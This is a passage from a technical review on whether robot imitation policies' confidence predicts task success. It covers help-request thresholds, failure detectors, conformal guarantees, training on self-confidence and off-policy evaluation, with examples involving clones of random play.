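A harder baseline to beat is forecasting the suite's overall success rate *p* every time, which gives a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). The raw number scored worse than this in all 22 combinations. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knows the success rate on a new task in advance. The raw number could also still be good at discriminating between successes and failures.

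Some of the errors came from too little confidence. UniVLA succeeded in 97.2% of the Spatial trials, so complete certainty on every trial would have produced an error of only 0.028. Most of its 0.162 error must therefore come from underconfidence. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the tokens are responsible. OpenVLA and MolmoAct predict each dimension of movement directly, while UniVLA and NORA predict compressed codes for actions, whose probabilities may be less closely related to success. Recalibration on known outcomes (Platt scaling) and averaging over reworded instructions both reduced the errors.

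### Confidence during an attempt

Zollo and Zemel tested whether a robot's confidence becomes better calibrated as it sees more of an attempt. They measured calibration at every percentage point of each attempt, using OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three suites. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse again, sometimes returning to where it started. The gap between the average confidence on successful and failed trials also tended to be widest around the middle. UniVLA showed the same pattern. A robot can't use this result directly because it doesn't know when it is halfway, which Zollo and Zemel worked out afterwards from the length of each attempt.

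The late decline happens because the policy's confidence is still about its next action. After an irreversible mistake, such as dropping an object out of reach, the chance of success is zero, but the policy may still be very sure of its next movement, perhaps because that movement is a standard recovery or the usual way to end the task. Its confidence can be justified as a prediction of what a demonstrator would do in that position.

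Averaging the confidence over all steps so far separated successes from failures better as the attempt went on, but generally increased the calibration error. By the end, the attempts with the lowest average confidence almost never succeeded, even though that confidence was still high. A monitor could therefore use the average to rank attempts, but treating it as a probability of success would be badly misleading.

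### Brief spikes that averages hide

The benefit of averaging doesn't extend to long tasks. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averaged OpenVLA's entropy over each attempt and tested how well the average separated failures from successes. Discrimination was 0.845 on the Spatial suite but 0.468, slightly worse than chance, on the long tasks of LIBERO-10. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) instead averaged the probability of OpenVLA's least certain movement dimension at each step over the attempt so far, and found a similar discrimination of 0.449 on LIBERO-10.

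Tang and colleagues use the term "averaging trap" for the way averaging entropy over a whole attempt can hide a short spike. Suppose a failed attempt lasts 500 steps, with an entropy of 0.5 except for 50 steps at 2.0 while the robot fumbles a grasp. Its average is 0.65. A successful attempt with a steady entropy of 0.7 has a higher average, so it is wrongly ranked as more likely to fail.

The proposed remedy is to average over a short sliding window and keep the highest average. With 50-step windows, the two attempts in the example score 2.0 and 0.7, which is the right order. On LIBERO-10, a window of 70 steps raised discrimination from 0.468 to 0.699. Giving more weight to moments when the robot's commands reversed direction brought it to 0.738, and tuning the weight of each movement dimension, to 0.838.

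Settings tuned on Spatial still reached 0.715 on LIBERO-10, so the tuning isn't just overfitting to one suite. But part of the improvement could come from how long the attempts run. A failed attempt usually runs until the time limit, so it contains more windows and there are more chances for one to score high.

Scoring an attempt by its single most uncertain step did worse than using the plain average, because successful attempts also have very short spikes in uncertainty during delicate movements. The best windows lasted about 50 to 90 steps, or 2.5 to 4.5 seconds, so the useful signal is evidently sustained uncertainty.

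Godwin's experiment also shows that the policy's network contains information about failure that its action probabilities don't reflect. A linear readout of the unchanged network's internal activity, trained on successes and failures, reached a discrimination of 0.64. Training the policy to be more confident in successful attempts than in failed ones raised the original measure from 0.449 to 0.733, while success fell slightly, from 58% to 55%. Godwin measured only how well confidence ranked successes above failures, so these numbers don't show whether the new confidence levels are calibrated.

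### Why confidence might track success

Zollo and Zemel argue that an attempt is more likely to succeed when the policy is in familiar states and gives its chosen actions a high probability. A low probability can be a sign of ambiguity, conditions that differ from the training data, or trouble with perception and control, all of which make failure more likely.

Good evidence supports the part about familiarity. In one experiment by Keller and colleagues, SmolVLA began with demonstrations for only three of ten LIBERO tasks. It succeeded in 70–88% of attempts at those three and almost always failed the other seven. After it had received more demonstrations, the researchers compared several uncertainty scores with a count of the demonstrations for each task. Averaged over both stages, the rank correlation with success was 0.82 for the count and 0.77 for the best uncertainty score.

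Within a task, where the count is the same for every attempt, the scores did much worse. The best had a discrimination of 0.61, and those based on entropy were near or below chance. Luck limits how well any score could do here, because 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated attempts at the same starting position.

These policies all learned from people doing assigned tasks, so each part of Zollo and Zemel's reasoning has to be checked again for random play.

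More demonstrations of a task usually help a policy that imitates them, because each one includes at least one useful action. Purely random play can visit a state just as often without showing which action is correct there, so the number of visits would not predict success.

When a policy imitates a purposeful demonstrator, low confidence marks the ambiguous points, where the demonstrator hesitates or varies. A perfect clone of evenly random play among four actions has 25% confidence everywhere, whether it is in a corridor with one sensible way forward or at a confusing junction. Its entropy is always at its maximum, so it never spikes at the junction.

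This clone's top probability is already at 25%, the lowest possible with four actions, so an unfamiliar state can only leave its confidence unchanged or raise it. If anything, high confidence would be a warning that the state is unfamiliar.

A drop in confidence could be a sign of a faulty sensor, because a clone of persistent random play is confident only while it can tell which way it is moving. But the drop would not be a sign of a worse action, because the clone's actions were no better than chance before it.

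### Prediction loss and success on the task

Designers often use the loss on held-out recordings to choose between policies, but it is a poor guide to task success for similar reasons.

The mismatch was visible by 2020 in agents that learned from people playing language games in a simulated playroom. Agents that combined cloning with practice in the environment followed instructions better than pure clones but predicted held-out human actions less well. In robotics, according to *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, the 2021 robomimic study found that the version of a policy with the lowest held-out loss could perform 50 to 100% worse than the best version.

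That 2026 study made the comparison on a real robot arm. The task was to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Four kinds of policy learned from 12 to 200 demonstrations, which a person recorded by operating the arm. The researcher scored 82 trained policies by the error in their output actions on 25 held-out demonstrations, then compared the scores with the results of 930 attempts on the robot.

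Within each kind of policy, those with lower error succeeded more often, but the correlation was no stronger than differences in the number of demonstrations alone would produce. The correlation disappeared among policies trained on the same demonstrations from different random starts. The error therefore reflected how much data a policy had seen and didn't otherwise help in choosing between policies.

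Across different kinds of policy at 200 demonstrations, those that predicted the demonstrator better generally did worse. The rank correlation between error and success was +0.90, but this covers only five training set-ups, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this high about one time in 24. The errors also covered different lengths of time for different policies. Even so, the diffusion policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts.

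In 96% of its attempts, that policy never moved the arm from its resting position. The recordings began with a short pause before the operator moved, and a clone can learn from the pause that an arm at rest usually stays at rest. Suppose the pause lasts one second, or 30 frames. In 29 of those frames, the next action is to stay still, so a perfect clone that has no information about how long it has waited assigns 97% probability to staying still. If it always takes its most probable action, it never moves. Held-out demonstrations can't reveal the problem, because the operator eventually moved in every one of them.

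Cutting the pause from the training data raised success from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while the error on held-out recordings increased slightly. Lighting also contributed to the failures, because the test room was dimmer than the room in the recordings. Under brighter light, the original policy started in 16 of 50 attempts instead of 2.

Prediction error was more useful once the arm had started. Among the attempts in which SmolVLA moved, prediction error had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success, which is strong and in the expected direction. Predicting the operator's movements well helped the robot finish because the operator was picking up the ball. Predicting random play well has no such benefit. A clone that copies the last action of a persistent script predicts the script much better than a uniform guess does, but it is no more likely to choose the correct direction.

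## Does asking for help when confidence is low still work?

Asking for help when confidence is low works only if low-confidence decisions are wrong more often than the rest. There is little reason to expect this of a policy cloned from random play, and sometimes its low-confidence decisions are wrong less often. The main alternative, asking for help in unfamiliar situations, probably fails too, because random play makes many situations familiar to the policy without showing it what to do in them.

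### The rule and what it needs

Under the usual rule, a policy acts when its confidence exceeds a threshold and otherwise hands over to a person or a stronger agent. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a version used during training, in which the robot also adds the expert's action to its demonstrations and retrains on them.

Suppose a policy faces 1,000 decisions and would get 30% of them right on its own. It acts alone on the 600 where its confidence is above a threshold. For the other 400, it asks a helper who is always right. If its confidence is unrelated to correctness, it gets 70% of the 600 wrong, or 420 decisions. Asking for help on 400 decisions chosen at random would give the same result on average.

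Now suppose the confident decisions are correct 20% of the time and the others 45%. The overall rate is still 30%, but the policy makes 480 errors on the 600 decisions it keeps, more than if it asked for help at random. If its confidence ranked decisions perfectly, it would keep all 300 correct decisions and make only 300 errors.

Without help, the policy would make 700 errors. Even the harmful ranking cuts that to 480, so it would look useful in a trial that compared asking with never asking. A fair trial would compare it with asking equally often at random.

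Asking for help when confidence is low requires discrimination, meaning that confidence tends to be higher for attempts that succeed than for attempts that fail. It does not require calibration. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to forecast whether a robot's attempt would succeed. Forecasting the overall success rate for every attempt gave the lowest calibration error, 0.017, but a discrimination score of only 0.5, because identical forecasts can't separate successes from failures. The paper's own method had a higher calibration error, 0.062, but a discrimination score of 0.876.

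Clones of random play can fail this requirement. A perfect clone of evenly random play has 25% confidence everywhere, so it either always asks for help or never does. A clone of the script that redraws its direction every ten steps has 25% confidence on its first step, when there is no last action to copy. With a threshold of 50%, it asks for help on that step. It is then 92.5% confident in repeating whatever the helper did, so it never asks again.

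With the drifting joystick, confidence can be worse than chance at identifying bad steps. The policy that imitates it is 97% confident after a step to the left and 91% confident after a step to the right. If the goal is on the right and the policy asks for help whenever its confidence is below 95%, it asks when it is moving toward the goal and acts alone when it is moving away.

### Confidence thresholds in 19 environments

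The broadest test of such rules is YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), which Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. At every step, a rule decides whether a novice or an expert controls the agent. The novice has mastered a set of training tasks but is tested on different ones, such as larger mazes or blocks in new colours. Designers must choose the rule without access to the expert or the test tasks.

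The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid worlds from MiniGrid, 11 video games from Procgen and five robot-arm tasks from CLIPort. Each step the expert takes carries a penalty, and the final score combines results for six penalty sizes.

Danesh and colleagues compared three main ways of deciding when to ask:

- The confidence rules hand over when a number computed from the novice's output falls below a threshold. They tried five such numbers, including top probability, margin and entropy.
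- The novelty rules use Deep SVDD, a network that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point. The novice hands over when an input lands too far from that point.
- The random rule hands over with a fixed probability at each step.

The thresholds and the fixed probability came from a simulation of the test that used only the training tasks. In the simulation, a deliberately weakened novice took the novice's role, and the real novice took the expert's role.

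No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, partly because many of the 23 methods were close variants that split the wins. The confidence rules clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Danesh and colleagues ran Deep SVDD with its default settings. The random rule beat more sophisticated methods in several environments.

Danesh and colleagues also trained a coordinator by reinforcement learning, giving it access to the expert and the test tasks. It did substantially better than the best ordinary method in 10 environments, which shows that better rules exist. In 15 environments, coordinators that received the raw observations did better than those that received only the novice's internal activity or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues suggest that a novice trained only to perform tasks may not acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own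 uncertainty.

The MiniGrid and Procgen novices were trained with reinforcement learning, while the CLIPort novices each learned by imitating 100 demonstrations. None learned from random play, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much random play harms these rules for asking for help. But it shows that a confidence threshold can do no better than asking at random, even when the novice is competent at its training tasks.

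Whether help would make a difference also matters. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a policy for robots exploring an area. In simulation, the policy beat a threshold rule. Its robots mostly asked for help when they were unlikely to make progress alone, and they asked more often when a person was likely to be able to help.

### Asking in unfamiliar states

Novelty detection measures how much a state differs from the training data, regardless of the policy's confidence. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) use it in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* to decide when an expert should take over during training. Their method, RND-DAgger, builds on DAgger. In DAgger, a policy acts, an expert labels every state the policy reaches with the right action, and the policy retrains on the larger dataset.

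RND-DAgger uses two extra networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each state into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to predict those numbers on the training states. It predicts well for states similar to those and poorly for others, so its error measures how novel a state is. When the error exceeds a threshold, the expert takes control and keeps it until the error has stayed low for a set number of steps. The expert's actions are added to the training data, and the policy and the second network are retrained.

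Biré and colleagues tested the method on a racing game, a 3D maze and a simulated running robot, using a program as the expert. The two rival methods hand control to the expert when the policy's action differs too much from the expert's, so they need the expert's action at every step. Ensemble-DAgger also hands over control when several clones disagree.

| Method | Race car: success, handovers | Maze: success, handovers | Running robot: reward, handovers |
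|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone | 88.3%, none | 36.7%, none | 2,455, none |
| Lazy-DAgger | 93.9%, 3,437 | 57.5%, 1,238 | 2,314, 312 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 95.2%, 2,785 | 62.6%, 2,871 | 2,489, 1,452 |
| RND-DAgger | 94.4%, 368 | 71.7%, 1,214 | 2,490, 708 |

RND-DAgger did best in the maze, and in the racing game it matched the other methods with far fewer handovers. On the running robot, rewards varied too much between runs to tell which method was better. In another racing test, this time with a human expert, RND-DAgger performed about as well as letting the expert decide when to step in, without requiring the expert to watch constantly.

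The method's core assumption, according to Biré and colleagues, is that the policy needs an expert only in states that its training data represent poorly. This is reasonable if an expert produced the training data, because the data then include the right action for every familiar state.

Huang and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, but their measure of familiarity has a neater mathematical interpretation. They give every step of every successful demonstration a random list of +1s and −1s, and train a network to predict the list. If a situation occurs *n* times with different random lists, the best prediction is their average. Positive and negative entries partly cancel, so each entry of that average has an expected square of 1/*n*. The network's output therefore gets smaller as a situation becomes more common.

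In a simulated test, a robot succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts without help. Brief help from an expert policy in the 10% of attempts that looked least familiar raised this to 94.7%, while helping in a random 9% gave 89.7%. However, Huang and colleagues chose the least familiar attempts by looking at complete recordings, which a robot can't do while it is acting. Helping in 30% of attempts also gave only 92.0%, less than the 94.0% from a rule that called the expert at a fixed time.

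### Detecting failures without examples of failure

Failure detectors apply the same idea to whole attempts. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successes. It computes a novelty score at each step and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that changes during the attempt. The score that worked best comes from a network that turns observations from successful demonstrations into ordinary bell-curve noise. An observation that turns into unusually large noise is probably unlike any in the demonstrations.

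Xu and colleagues justify this by noting that in imitation learning "training data naturally consists of successful trajectories", so a failed attempt must be unusual. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes left unflagged, so guessing scores 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, but these figures use whichever detection score worked best in each setting, which nobody would know in advance. When the real robots started in unusual conditions, thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every success as a failure.

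False alarms of this kind are a general problem. *EqC* (2026) points out that policies can succeed in unfamiliar scenes and often fail in familiar ones, for example when an object slips. FIPER, the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore raises an alarm only if both the two-network measure of novelty and the entropy of the robot's sampled actions stay high for a short time.

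Across five tasks, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 78%, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect's best score. Novelty alone scored 67% and entropy alone 74%. The balance between missed failures and false alarms depended heavily on the design:

| Signs required | Type of threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | one level for the whole attempt | 59% | 13% |
| Both | band around the average success | 72% | 16% |
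| Both | separate level for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Either | one level for the whole attempt | 93% | 57% |
| Either | band around the average success | 98% | 82% |
| Either | separate level for each moment | 100% | 95% |

*Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) describes another detector, which uses a vision-language model to discard harmless anomalies but still takes expert demonstrations as its standard of normal behaviour. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) similarly uses successful attempts to set its alarm threshold.

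### Why random play should undermine these detectors

None of these studies trained a policy on random play, so what follows is an inference from how the detectors work.

A novelty detector responds to how often the recordings visited a state, which in random play has nothing to do with competence. Suppose a robot takes 100,000 random steps in a maze of 100 squares. It visits each square about 1,000 times on average, so Huang and colleagues' measure would be about 0.001, and each square would count as being as familiar as if an expert had visited it 1,000 times. A clone that relied on this detector would almost never ask for help, although it needs help nearly everywhere.

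Starting RND-DAgger from random-play data would leave most of the errors uncorrected. The expert would take over only in the few unfamiliar squares, so the familiar ones would keep their random labels. Plain DAgger would do better because the expert labels every state the policy reaches.

The detector could even trigger a request for help at the wrong time. Random play rarely produces a long series of correct choices, so the states near a distant goal may be the least familiar. The robot could wander near its starting point without triggering a request, then trigger one as it approached the goal.

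Failure detectors also need successes as a reference. If designers used the random recordings as examples of normal behaviour, aimless wandering would count as normal and purposeful movement might be flagged. They could instead collect the clone's own successes, but these may be scarce. Goal-conditioned cloning on the "explore" data succeeds 2% of the time in the medium maze, so collecting 50 successes would take about 2,500 attempts. Many of those successes would be lucky and would look much like failures until the end. A detector that can't tell the two apart flags the same share of each, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 50%.

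Checking entropy as well wouldn't help with a perfect clone of evenly random play. The clone's entropy is always at its maximum, so it can't rise above the level seen in successful attempts. FIPER requires both signs to raise an alarm, so it would never raise one for this clone.

One published result offers weak support for this. In *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) ask an expert to label states that are far from any already labelled. On two of three simulated tasks, they needed about 65% and 48% fewer labels than the competing method that used the fewest. On the third, a hopping robot, they needed 33% more. The expert there usually fell after a few hops, and Firouzkouhi and colleagues say that this mixture of success and failure made novelty less informative. The support is weak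 because the tasks differ in other ways too, and their method still reached the expert's level in 24 of 25 runs on the hopping robot.

Novelty detection can still be useful, because a clone of random play is no better at choosing actions in a new room than in a familiar one, and the new room may contain new dangers. But the lack of a warning in a familiar room is no evidence that the clone will act correctly there.

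### What conformal thresholds guarantee

Many of these methods set their thresholds with conformal prediction, which comes with a mathematical guarantee. In the simplest version, a designer collects N scores, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 99 scores and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest. If a new score comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, ignoring ties.

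This argument works for any score, even a random number. What the guarantee means depends on where the calibration scores came from.

Firouzkouhi and colleagues calibrate on states that the policy visits, without knowing whether its actions there are correct, so their α is a target for how often the robot asks for help. They acknowledge that this rate isn't strictly guaranteed, because successive states resemble each other and the policy changes during training. At α = 93%, the robot would ask for help in about 93% of states if nothing changed. In practice, it made about 28% as many requests as plain DAgger on one task and 3% as many on another. They keep the threshold fixed so that requests become rarer as the expert's labels accumulate.

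FAIL-Detect and FIPER calibrate on successful attempts, so their guarantees limit false alarms but not missed failures. A detector that sounded an alarm in a random 5% of attempts would satisfy a 5% limit on false alarms and miss 95% of failures. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* says that its guarantee concerns recognising successes, "not failures".

Even the limit on false alarms can fail when conditions change. The FIPER results average over settings meant to allow 1% to 10% false alarms. When an alarm required both signs, the two types of threshold with the guarantee flagged 13% and 16% of successes. A likely reason is that the guarantee covers only successes under the original conditions, while the tests included changed objects and starting positions. The third type, which sets a separate level for each moment, has no such guarantee because each attempt has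 many chances to cross the threshold.

A guarantee about correctness requires calibration data that record what was correct. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) collected such data for a robot arm. The robot samples ten possible plans and predicts their outcomes, and a vision-language model scores how well each outcome fits the user's instruction. People marked the correct options in 80 calibration cases. Conformal prediction then gives the robot a set of options that should contain all the correct ones at least 85% of the time, if the predicted outcomes are described accurately. If the set contains one plan, the robot acts. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user, and if it contains only "none of the above", the robot requests a physical correction.

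This guarantee would still hold under random play, but only because the robot would ask for help with every decision. Suppose four actions are equally likely to be correct and the clone gives each a probability of 25%. Any three of them include the correct one only 75% of the time, so a set that meets the 85% target must contain all four. A clone that has memorised its data instead gives 100% to one action and is right 25% of the time. In the other 75% of calibration cases, it gives the correct action a probability of zero, so the threshold has to admit actions with zero probability, and the set again contains all four.

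## What happens when a policy is trained or evaluated by its own confidence?

A policy that trains on its own most confident attempts improves if those attempts succeed more often than the rest, and gets worse if they succeed less often. Confident attempts often do succeed more when the policy was cloned from skilled demonstrations, but we have no reason to expect this when it was cloned from random play. Researchers use a clone's confidence differently when they estimate, from old recordings, how well another policy would do. The clone then only needs to predict the demonstrator accurately, which a clone of random play can do well.

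### Turning confidence into a reward

Reinforcement learning normally needs someone or something to report whether an attempt succeeded. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Instincts*, use the policy's own confidence instead, so that a robot can keep learning without anyone judging its attempts. Their method repeats five steps:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at the same instruction, sampling its actions so that the attempts differ.
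2. The software scores each attempt by its average log-likelihood per action. (A sum would favour short attempts.)
3. The most confident attempt becomes the "expert" for that task and competes for a place in a pool of the five most confident experts so far.
4. Each attempt earns a reward for moving like the new expert and like the most similar expert in the pool, with allowance for differences in speed.
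5. Training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy.

The method assumes that confident attempts tend to succeed. Chen and colleagues checked this on 2,000 attempts by OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA, and found that success rose with confidence. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, the correlation was 0.58 before training and 0.86 after 200 training steps. With GR00T, a policy that produces continuous movements, the attempts chosen as experts succeeded 96% of the time, compared with about 64% for all attempts.

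The table shows success rates before and after training. The one-shot policies had only a single demonstration to learn from.

| Policy and tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, average of four LIBERO suites | 91.0% | 97.2% |
| π0 (continuous actions), same suites | 57.7% | 81.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, five two-armed tasks | 37.8% | 59.1% |
| One-shot OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 63.6% | 84.0% |
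| One-shot OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 54.9% | 74.6% |
| One-shot OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 59.6% | 83.6% |
| One-shot OpenVLA-OFT, long tasks | 17.3% | 11.0% |

For comparison, a method that trains on true success signals reached 99.1% on the four suites.

These gains are hard to reconcile with Godwin's finding that OpenVLA's confidence ranked attempts at the long tasks slightly worse than chance, but the two measurements differ in several ways. Godwin scored unfinished attempts by their least certain dimension of movement, and the policy always took its top action. The correlations on the Spatial suite may also partly reflect differences between its ten tasks, since a policy can be both more confident and more successful on the easy ones. The training method needs confidence to predict success among attempts at the same task. The 96% success rate of GR00T's experts is better evidence that it does,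 though it comes from a different policy.

### The condition for improvement

Suppose a policy gives 50% to a wrong action, 30% to the right one and 20% to another wrong one. Training on confidence multiplies each action's probability by a weight that grows with the probability itself. In the simplest version the weight equals the probability, so each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. They become 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and 87%, 11% and 2% after two. The policy is now much more confident, but it chooses the right action about a third as often as before.

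Squaring is a special case of a formula in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that if the reward is the average log-likelihood, the ideal update raises each attempt's probability to a power greater than one. The power is two if each attempt is a single action and the penalty for changing the policy has a strength of one. Squaring has the same effect on the policy as halving its temperature, except that the change is permanent and the next round builds on it.

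A short formula gives the general condition. Let w be the weight that training gives an attempt, and let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success rate after one exact update is

new rate = old rate + Cov(w, Y) / average w

The covariance is positive when successful attempts have a higher average weight than failed ones. In the example, the successful action has a weight of 0.30, while failures average 0.41, so the success rate falls.

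The next table shows the effect of repeated squaring on clones from earlier sections. The last row is a clone trained on recordings of evenly random play in which one action happened to appear slightly too often, so its probabilities are 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%.

| Clone | Top probability at start | After 2 rounds | After 4 rounds | After 7 rounds | Chance that the top action is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
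| Noisy expert (90% random choices) | 32.5% | 59% | 99% | over 99% | 100% |
| Drifting joystick | 70% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 25% |
| Evenly random play | 26% | 29% | 43% | 99% | 25% |

Training a policy on its own confidence improves the clone of a noisy expert, because that clone's most probable action was already correct. It doesn't help the clone of random play, which starts out appropriately unsure and ends up 99% confident in an action that is right a quarter of the time.

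Persistent random play is worse, because its clone can be most confident in its least useful attempts. If the clone learned from the script that redraws its direction every ten steps, an attempt that goes straight for 100 steps has an average log-likelihood of about −0.08, while one with five turns scores about −0.26. Training would therefore treat the attempt with the fewest turns in each batch as the expert, and in a maze where the goal lies around several corners, this would teach the robot to drive into a wall.

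### Weak starting policies

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop from 17.3% to 11.0% on the long tasks to a weak starting policy. In one batch they examined, the attempt with the highest confidence had stopped early, while attempts that got further had lower confidence. They say the policy knew the early stages of the task better, so an attempt that never left those stages had a higher average confidence. Rewarding similarity to the most confident attempt taught the policy to stop early too.

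A single batch can't show how often this happened. But at a success rate of 17.3%, about 22% of batches of eight would contain no success even if every task were equally hard, and any expert chosen from those batches would be a failure.

Chen and colleagues report that confidence still correlated with success across attempts by a LIBERO-10 policy that succeeded about 17% of the time. A positive overall correlation is evidently not enough. The most confident attempt also has to be better than average, and copying its movements has to reproduce its success.

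### Why gains can reverse

Even a policy that improves at first can get worse with more training. Suppose a policy gives 36% to one wrong action, 34% to the right action and 1% to each of 30 other wrong actions. The first squaring nearly eliminates the rare mistakes, which raises the right action to 47%. After that, the most likely wrong action keeps gaining probability, and the right action falls to 44%, 39%, 29% and 14% over the next four rounds.

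Chen and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they used confidence itself as the reward. Success on the long tasks rose from 86.5% to about 90%, then fell to around 84–85%. They suggest that this reward penalizes successful attempts that have lower confidence than others in the batch. Success reached 95.3% when they used confidence only to choose experts and rewarded movements similar to the experts'.

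He and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding it for agreeing with its own most common answer. At first it performed as well as a model trained on the true answers. Later, its accuracy fell while its agreement with itself kept rising. They tried five rewards based on confidence or agreement, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. The most stable lasted about 1,000 training steps.

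They also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

Some of this evidence is favourable. In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), accuracy rose along with confidence in two language models on standard maths tests, and rewards based on confidence worked better than random ones. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on 128 problems or fewer did not cause a collapse, while training on 512 or more did. In one run, the model's most common answer was wrong for almost all of 32 training problems, yet its scores on other maths tests improved. The association between confidence and correctness therefore matters most on the test problems, because a model can memorise a few wrong answers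 and still benefit from being more decisive elsewhere.

When a model trains on many problems, its errors can spread. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes a sharp threshold in the number of problems. Above it, the model's self-assessed reward approaches its maximum while its accuracy falls to chance, because the model converges on the same answer to every problem, much as the drifting joystick goes left everywhere. Models that started out confident enough never collapsed this way, but they also never changed any of their answers, including the wrong ones.

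### Acting greedily when confident

Confidence can also change how a policy behaves without further training. *SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a policy's action sampling and visual attention as the robot moves. The policy takes almost exactly its most probable action when it is sure, and samples more freely when it is unsure. It also widens its visual attention when its uncertainty rises above the recent average, and narrows it when uncertainty falls.

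The uncertainty score compares the policy's probabilities with two extremes, one with nearly all the probability on the top action and one with equal probability on every action. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first extreme minus the divergence from the second. Choi and colleagues present this as capturing both how spread out the probabilities are and how strongly the policy favours its top choice. But the formula simplifies to

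u = −ln V + (1 − p) ln((V − 1)/ε)

where V is the number of possible actions, p is the top probability and ε is the tiny probability that the first extreme leaves for all the other actions (10⁻¹² in the main experiments). This drops a negligible term that also depends only on p. How the remaining probability is divided among the other actions makes no difference.

The sampling temperature is a maximum value multiplied by 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u is the score, so it is close to either zero or the maximum except over a narrow range of scores. OpenVLA has 256 possible values per dimension of movement and a maximum temperature of 1. Its temperature is close to 1 when the top probability is 50%, 0.5 when it is about 83%, and about 0.01 when it is 97%.

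The method raised OpenVLA's average success on LIBERO from 75.7% to 81.5%. On the long tasks, adjusting both temperature and attention raised success from 52.7% to 63.3%, while adjusting only temperature gave 58.0% and adjusting only attention gave 56.0%. On a real robot arm, with 24 attempts per task, OpenVLA's success rose from 36.1% to 55.6% on three familiar tasks and from 22.9% to 39.6% on two with unfamiliar objects.

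Using one minus the top probability as the uncertainty score gave only 56.0% on the long tasks. Both this score and the full formula depend only on the top probability, so the full formula's advantage must come from how steeply it changes with that probability.

Choi and colleagues say that the score measures "conviction, not correctness". To check whether conviction is still informative, they compared average top probability with success over 6,000 LIBERO attempts, and success dropped sharply where the average was lowest. This supports exploring when confidence is low, but it is weaker support for committing when confidence is high, particularly in a changed scene. When object positions were swapped in the long tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 0% of attempts with or without the method.

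The rule would make a clone of persistent random play go straight even more often. With four directions and a maximum temperature of 1, the clone's 92.5% confidence gives a temperature of 0.68, which raises the probability of continuing to 98.5%. The clone then turns about once every 67 steps instead of once every 13. A clone of evenly random play would hardly change, because its low confidence keeps the temperature near 1.

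### Estimating a policy's value from old recordings

Sometimes it is too costly or dangerous to try out a new policy, as when the policy chooses medical treatments. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well it would do from recordings of a different decision-maker. A common method, importance weighting, multiplies each recording's total reward by

w = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / d(aₜ | sₜ)

where d is the demonstrator's probability for the recorded action and the product covers every step. If the new policy takes an action 50% of the time and the demonstrator took it 25% of the time, recordings of that action count double. The average of the weighted rewards estimates the new policy's value.

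Researchers usually don't know d for a human demonstrator, so they train a clone and use its probabilities instead. Suppose the true probability of an action is 0.25 but the clone gives 0.9. The weight for that step is then too small by a factor of 3.6. If this happens at ten steps, the recording's weight is too small by a factor of 3.6¹⁰, or about 366,000.

Many researchers divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of recordings, which cancels errors only if all recordings share them. If the clone is overconfident about one recording and accurate about another, the first recording's weight relative to the second is 366,000 times too small.

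Evaluating with recordings that the clone never trained on can cause the opposite error. On new recordings of random play, the clone that memorised its data assigns a probability of only 1% to the demonstrator's action three quarters of the time, which makes the weight for that step 25 times too large. In about 6% of ten-step recordings, this happens at every step, and the weight for the whole recording is about 95 trillion times too large.

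*Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues, 2018) found that in a simulated navigation task with five actions and 15 steps, an average error of 0.06 in the estimated probabilities could put the value estimate off by more than 50%. Small errors matter because they multiply from step to step. An estimate of 0.31 instead of 0.25 at all 15 steps would make the weight 25 times too small, though in practice some errors cancel.

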